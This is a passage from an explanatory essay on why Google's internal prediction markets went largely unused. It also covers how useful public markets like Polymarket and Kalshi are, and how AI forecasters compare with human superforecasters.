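Hal Varian, who helped set up Prophit, gave a different explanation in an interview with Cowen that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He said the events Google most wanted to forecast were too sensitive to put on the market. If a few people know that Google may buy another company and Google opens a market on the deal, "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider", and US securities law restricts insiders from trading the shares of the companies concerned.

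According to *Prediction Markets Summit*, Cowgill described the same legal problem in December 2005, when the market was eight months old, so Varian didn't invent it as an excuse after Prophit closed.

Bell, a law professor, explains that play money deals with most of the legal risks of an internal market, but a price can still be inside information. A company could remove that risk by publishing its prices, but that would give away its secrets. Bell's other suggestions include separate markets for senior insiders, warnings to everyone who trades, and decoy questions with false prices. But a market restricted to insiders might be too small, since perhaps a dozen people know about a planned acquisition and Siegel recommends at least 15 to 20 traders per market.

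Employees can now profit from company secrets by betting on public prediction markets as well as by trading shares. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, reports that US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on one such market, Polymarket, by betting on search trends. The charges concern an outside market, but they give a company's lawyers another reason to keep sensitive questions off an internal one.

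Varian's argument explains why Google never asked certain questions, but not why managers ignored the forecasts they had, such as those for launch dates and Gmail's user numbers.

### Telling the explanations apart

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than they are about why. They blame clumsy software, the difficulty of writing good questions, and disruption to working relationships, and they advised Upstart against a company-wide market. They also sell forecasts themselves and list their own firm among the alternatives.

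Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland read the evidence differently. Sempere points out that companies happily buy machine-learning software that forecasts sales, so he suspects that prediction markets cost too much and perform too poorly, and doubts that managers are protecting their status. This is a good argument against the idea that managers dislike all accurate forecasts, but a weaker one against Schwarz's explanation, because a sales model doesn't reveal that a manager's own staff don't believe her. Yagudin worries more about morale. Lifland isn't sure whether companies gave up because the markets weren't worth the cost, because managers felt threatened, or because nobody could measure the improvement.

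Sempere also argues that if these markets were worthwhile, companies such as Google would already be using one. Google was using one when the three wrote their report in October 2021. Gleangen had opened the year before, but Google didn't announce it until that December. Outsiders can easily miss a private market, so the fact that they haven't heard of one is weak evidence that companies have given up on the idea.

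In his slides on Microsoft's market, Hanson proposed listing the possible explanations, working out where their predictions differ and checking them against many companies. If managers don't need the forecasts, they would ignore forecasts about deadlines and outside events alike. If they find the forecasts unwelcome, they would object mainly to those about their own work. Microsoft fits the second pattern, because the resistance came from managers whose failings the market could expose.

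The evidence from Google is less clear. Schwarz, Cowgill and Alexander's informants describe managers who paid little attention, and none of them mentions a manager trying to shut a market down. Those managers may have had no use for the forecasts, or they may have disliked them and found them easy to ignore. The end of Prophit suggests that few managers relied on it, since otherwise someone would probably have kept it going after its founders left, but it doesn't show which reason they had.

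A company could test this by sending some project managers their forecasts privately and copying in the bosses of others. If managers acted on the private forecasts but disputed the shared ones, the problem would more likely be that their bosses could see them. If managers ignored both, the forecasts probably contained nothing they could use.

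## What does the essay teach about forecasting technology and AI?

Some of Gleangen's questions concerned Google's own plans, such as whether it would build language models into Gmail and how large its next LaMDA model would be. Schwarz admits, in a passage of the essay that a reader quotes in mfro's thread, that executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would put language models into Outlook and how large OpenAI's next GPT model would be.

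Schwarz concludes that forecasts of a company's own progress run into its internal politics, but "Forecasting competitors' progress has almost none of these problems." Nobody at Google is embarrassed if Microsoft ships Outlook late, and nobody there can delay Outlook to win a bet. Schwarz told readers that forecasts about regulators have the same advantage.

Prophit's results give this some support, because its optimism bias came entirely from questions whose outcomes employees could influence. But Google had asked about competitors since 2005, when Prophit's traders bet on Apple's plans for an Intel-based Mac. The only two forecasts known to have influenced Google's managers concerned a late hire and a late project, both internal problems that managers had the power to fix. If managers learn that Microsoft will probably ship in March, they still have to work out how to respond.

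A forecast about a competitor is therefore most useful when a decision already depends on it. Suppose that rushing a feature into Gmail would cost Google $4 million in delayed work elsewhere, and that letting Microsoft get there first would cost $10 million. Rushing pays if the chance that Microsoft ships by spring is above 40%. If the forecast moves from 60% to 75%, it doesn't help the executive, because she would rush either way. If it moves from 50% to 30%, she can decide not to rush, which saves Google $1 million on average. It's harder to say what an executive would have done with a forecast of the next GPT model's size.

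### What employees know about other companies

Google's engineers know less about Outlook than about Gmail. Most of them know only what they read and hear about Microsoft, so on questions about it, the market loses much of its advantage over any other group of well-informed people.

Scattered pieces of public information can still be useful when combined. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited transcript of a 2026 interview, Schwarz says that his company worked out in 2024 how OpenAI's revenue divided between consumers, businesses and software developers. Without needing a market or anyone employed by OpenAI, it pieced the answer together from dozens of leaks, rumours and other data points at a time when, he says, press reports had it wrong.

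Some Google employees have friends at rival firms. A reader in mfro's thread warned that these circles are small enough for people to use forecasts as taunts, or to conspire with friends at a competitor to win a prize. Gleangen's prizes were too small to make such conspiracies a serious worry. It is more likely that a friend would accidentally reveal a secret and the trader would bet on it. The forecast would then be accurate because Google had collected a competitor's secret, and Google's lawyers might object to that even more than to a market on the company's own plans.

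Another reader, who had run a large forecasting project, wasn't sure that "forecasting" was the right way to think about the questions executives cared about. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI may already have settled the size of an unreleased model. Outsiders are then guessing at what somebody there already knows, more than predicting an event.

### Who wants the forecasts?

In his 2026 essay for Asterisk, Schwarz asks whether anyone except the bettors has a use for the prices on public prediction markets. Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, now handle billions of dollars a month, so the old complaint that prediction markets have too few bettors no longer applies to them. But about 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, and more than 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections.

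To find the rest, he collected about 194,000 markets, nearly all from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed whole categories that he considered useless, which left 13,500. He then used his own company's AI tools to pick out markets that might help people track risks, interpret news, anticipate policy, hold leaders to account or learn something new. That left 6,797, or 3.5% of the original 194,000.

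The figure depends heavily on his judgement, since he adjusted the criteria until he was satisfied with the results. He also excluded markets on company earnings, which he grants could be useful in theory but found formulaic. A company that wanted to watch its competitors might have kept them.

Schwarz found a good match between what people bet on and what readers find useful only in risk monitoring, which had 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion in trading. He thinks, for example, that energy traders and shipping companies benefited from forecasts of how the 2026 Iran war would develop. But a story has to be big before enough people bet on it, so even these markets track known dangers but seldom reveal new ones.

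Public-health markets did much worse. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They attracted only $8,000 each on average. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders in one market put the chance of Germany's cases passing a certain level at 3%, and cases then passed it. Schwarz found no sign that a hospital system or disease-control agency had adopted the forecasts.

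He also checked whether heavier trading made prices more accurate, by comparing each market's outcome with its prices 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled. It did in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but he found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract poorly informed bettors, or a few people staking large sums. The accuracy of the useful markets improved only until early 2025. Trading in the typical useful market has fallen by about half since the 2024 US election, from $81,000 to $42,000.

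Schwarz thinks the public markets on AI, which ought to be what Google's executives were missing, are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. He counts a few dozen, with $25 million in trading, on which lab will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" covers only the next few days. Kalshi picks the winner by the rankings on Arena, a website where users vote for the model whose answer they prefer, so bettors are predicting which model will be most popular there.

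A short horizon also favours insiders. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, and Schwarz thinks the right insiders probably have decisively better information on most short-term questions. Their trades can make a price accurate by revealing what a company has already decided, which may be news to the public but isn't much use to someone planning two years ahead.

Metaculus avoids many of these faults. According to Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, "with minimal institutional impact". Institutions haven't taken up its conditional forecasts either. Metaculus is outside these institutions and has no managers there to offend, which suggests that office politics isn't the whole reason forecasts go unused.

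### What makes a question worth asking

Schwarz told Collier that the easiest way for Polymarket and Kalshi to improve is to write better questions. Metaculus and academic researchers also have trouble producing enough good ones. He thinks most questions fail because they are trivial. After half an hour of research, forecasters have little more to learn, and all the good ones reach about the same answer. With a good question, further research keeps changing the forecaster's mind. The AI forecasting company Mantic has announced a contest for question writers in which disagreement among good forecasters counts as one sign of a good question.

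This is a sensible way to find questions that test forecasters, but it can pick the wrong questions for a manager. A question about the size of the next GPT model would score well, even if no decision depended on the answer. The method would also rank Google's unfilled executive post low, because after six missed quarters any competent forecaster would have bet against the hire, even though the leaders still needed to hear that.

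Forecasters also aren't good at answering questions about AI. Schwarz told Collier, without giving numbers, that the best accuracy anyone achieves on the future of AI is "not that much better than random chance", whereas forecasts of macroeconomic figures come closer to perfect. If he is right, Google's executives would have gained less from asking about GPT than his essay implies, because an honest forecast might have been a range too wide to plan around.

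### How good are AI forecasters?

Schwarz now expects AI to take over from prediction markets. He ends his Asterisk essay by predicting that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, will become "the only forecaster anyone will ever want to ask about the future". A market gives a price, but a chatbot can also explain its answer, answer follow-up questions and suggest what to do. Schwarz expects readers to prefer Claude's answer to Polymarket's even when Claude's is less accurate.

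Schwarz has a commercial interest in this, because FutureSearch sells AI forecasts. He has also been wrong about a similar prediction. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, he says he once strongly expected large, visible prediction markets to lead to wiser government, and that events have "basically" falsified this.

The evidence on accuracy has moved quickly in his favour. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the latest round, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Choosing the right bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

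People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer contest still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches.

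A third comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them on its benchmark. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms, often about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

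In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects to this comparison because the human and AI forecasters answered completely different questions. His company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so he has a stake in the answer too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it describes the sample as small.

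*Not So Fast* also criticises AI forecasters that follow market prices. In its example, about the US Federal Reserve, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts in response to prominent news, and they were right. An AI that starts from the market price would have moved with the market. This matters for Schwarz's prediction because ForecastBench takes many of its questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites, and lets AI systems use outside information. If the AI systems get some of their accuracy from the crowd's forecasts, they would be less accurate without the crowd.

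These results also come mainly from systems built for forecasting. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Schwarz acknowledges in Asterisk that ordinary chatbots aren't yet trained to forecast accurately. A manager who asks one a question may get a much worse answer than the tournament results suggest.

Many AI forecasts can share a single mistake. Schwarz told his interviewers that after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, he combined 33 smaller forecasts to predict when access would return. Every scenario assumed that Americans would get the model back before foreigners, but everyone got it back at once. Prophit had a milder version of this problem, because employees at neighbouring desks made similar trades. However, a market has some chance of including a trader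 who doesn't share the assumption.

### What AI would have changed at Google

Nothing above tests an AI forecaster inside a company like Google, so we can only infer its likely effect there. Of the problems that Cowgill and Zitzewitz list for corporate markets, AI should help most with thin trading and weak incentives. Schwarz says that a market is an inefficient way to get forecasts from AI, because an AI will do the research on request, without the incentives that people need. A company using AI forecasts wouldn't need prizes, a leaderboard or bets on the World Series to attract traders.

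It would also save a lot of staff time. Schwarz puts the price of one of his company's best forecasts at a dollar or two, while Yagudin and colleagues estimated that a market question costs $1,000 or more in wages. The cheap forecast isn't a full substitute, though, because it draws on public information, while employees were supposed to contribute what they knew from their work.

An AI has no project of its own to overrate, but it could still pick up other people's optimism. New hires who traded on Prophit seem to have mistaken company targets for forecasts, and an AI that reads the same planning documents could make the same mistake.

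Secrecy would be easier to manage with an AI forecaster than with a prediction market. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of Gleangen's questions were confidential because they concerned company matters, yet thousands of employees took part. A dozen people planning an acquisition could consult an AI without telling anyone else in the company. They would still have to run it on Google's own computers or trust the supplier with the secret, and make sure its web searches didn't reveal the plan.

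The harder problem is how the AI would learn what employees know. Collier asked Schwarz how AI could replace a market that combines information from many people. Schwarz answered that a language model also combines information, from its training data and whatever it looks up. That works for knowledge somebody has written down, but an engineer who suspects a launch will slip may never write that down. Google could let an AI read bug reports and internal messages, which probably contain many such warnings, but employees who knew this might write less candidly.

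AI should replace an employee market most easily on questions about competitors, because employees have little private information to add. Schwarz wishes Gleangen had included these questions. The case for a market is stronger on Google's own projects, where employees know things an AI can't look up, but those forecasts also cause trouble with managers.

An unwelcome answer would be just as unwelcome from an AI. A manager might be more willing to ask for one in private, where her boss can't see it, but she could also more easily ignore it or rephrase the question until she got an answer she liked. The low price on Google's executive hire showed its leaders that their own staff had noticed the delay, which a chatbot's estimate would not have done. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that visible markets may likewise influence the public more than private conversations with chatbots do, because most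 decisions follow social norms.

Cheaper forecasts also wouldn't help managers decide what to ask. Schwarz showed his company's first AI forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers, and was shocked that they couldn't think of anything to forecast, although they spent all day making decisions that depended on what would happen next. That early system wasn't very accurate, which may have reduced their interest. De Neufville also thinks that using forecasts may be harder than producing them, since a decision-maker needs to know why something is likely and what would change it. He expects AI to help because it can examine many alternatives faster and more cheaply than a team of people.

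Some organisations have begun to publish forecasts made by AI. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts by human experts. Readers can compare the two, but this doesn't show that anyone has changed a plan because of the forecasts.

AI companies may be a better example of demand for forecasts. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said that OpenAI hired superforecasters to evaluate the release of GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind later hired some to look into Gemini. He didn't say what the companies asked or whether the answers changed anything, and he has signed confidentiality agreements with several leading labs. But a model release requires someone to make a decision by a certain date, whereas Gleangen's question about the size of LaMDA wasn't tied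 to a decision. Google already had thousands of employees forecasting on Gleangen, so if DeepMind went to outsiders, it may have preferred a few proven forecasters who could keep a secret.
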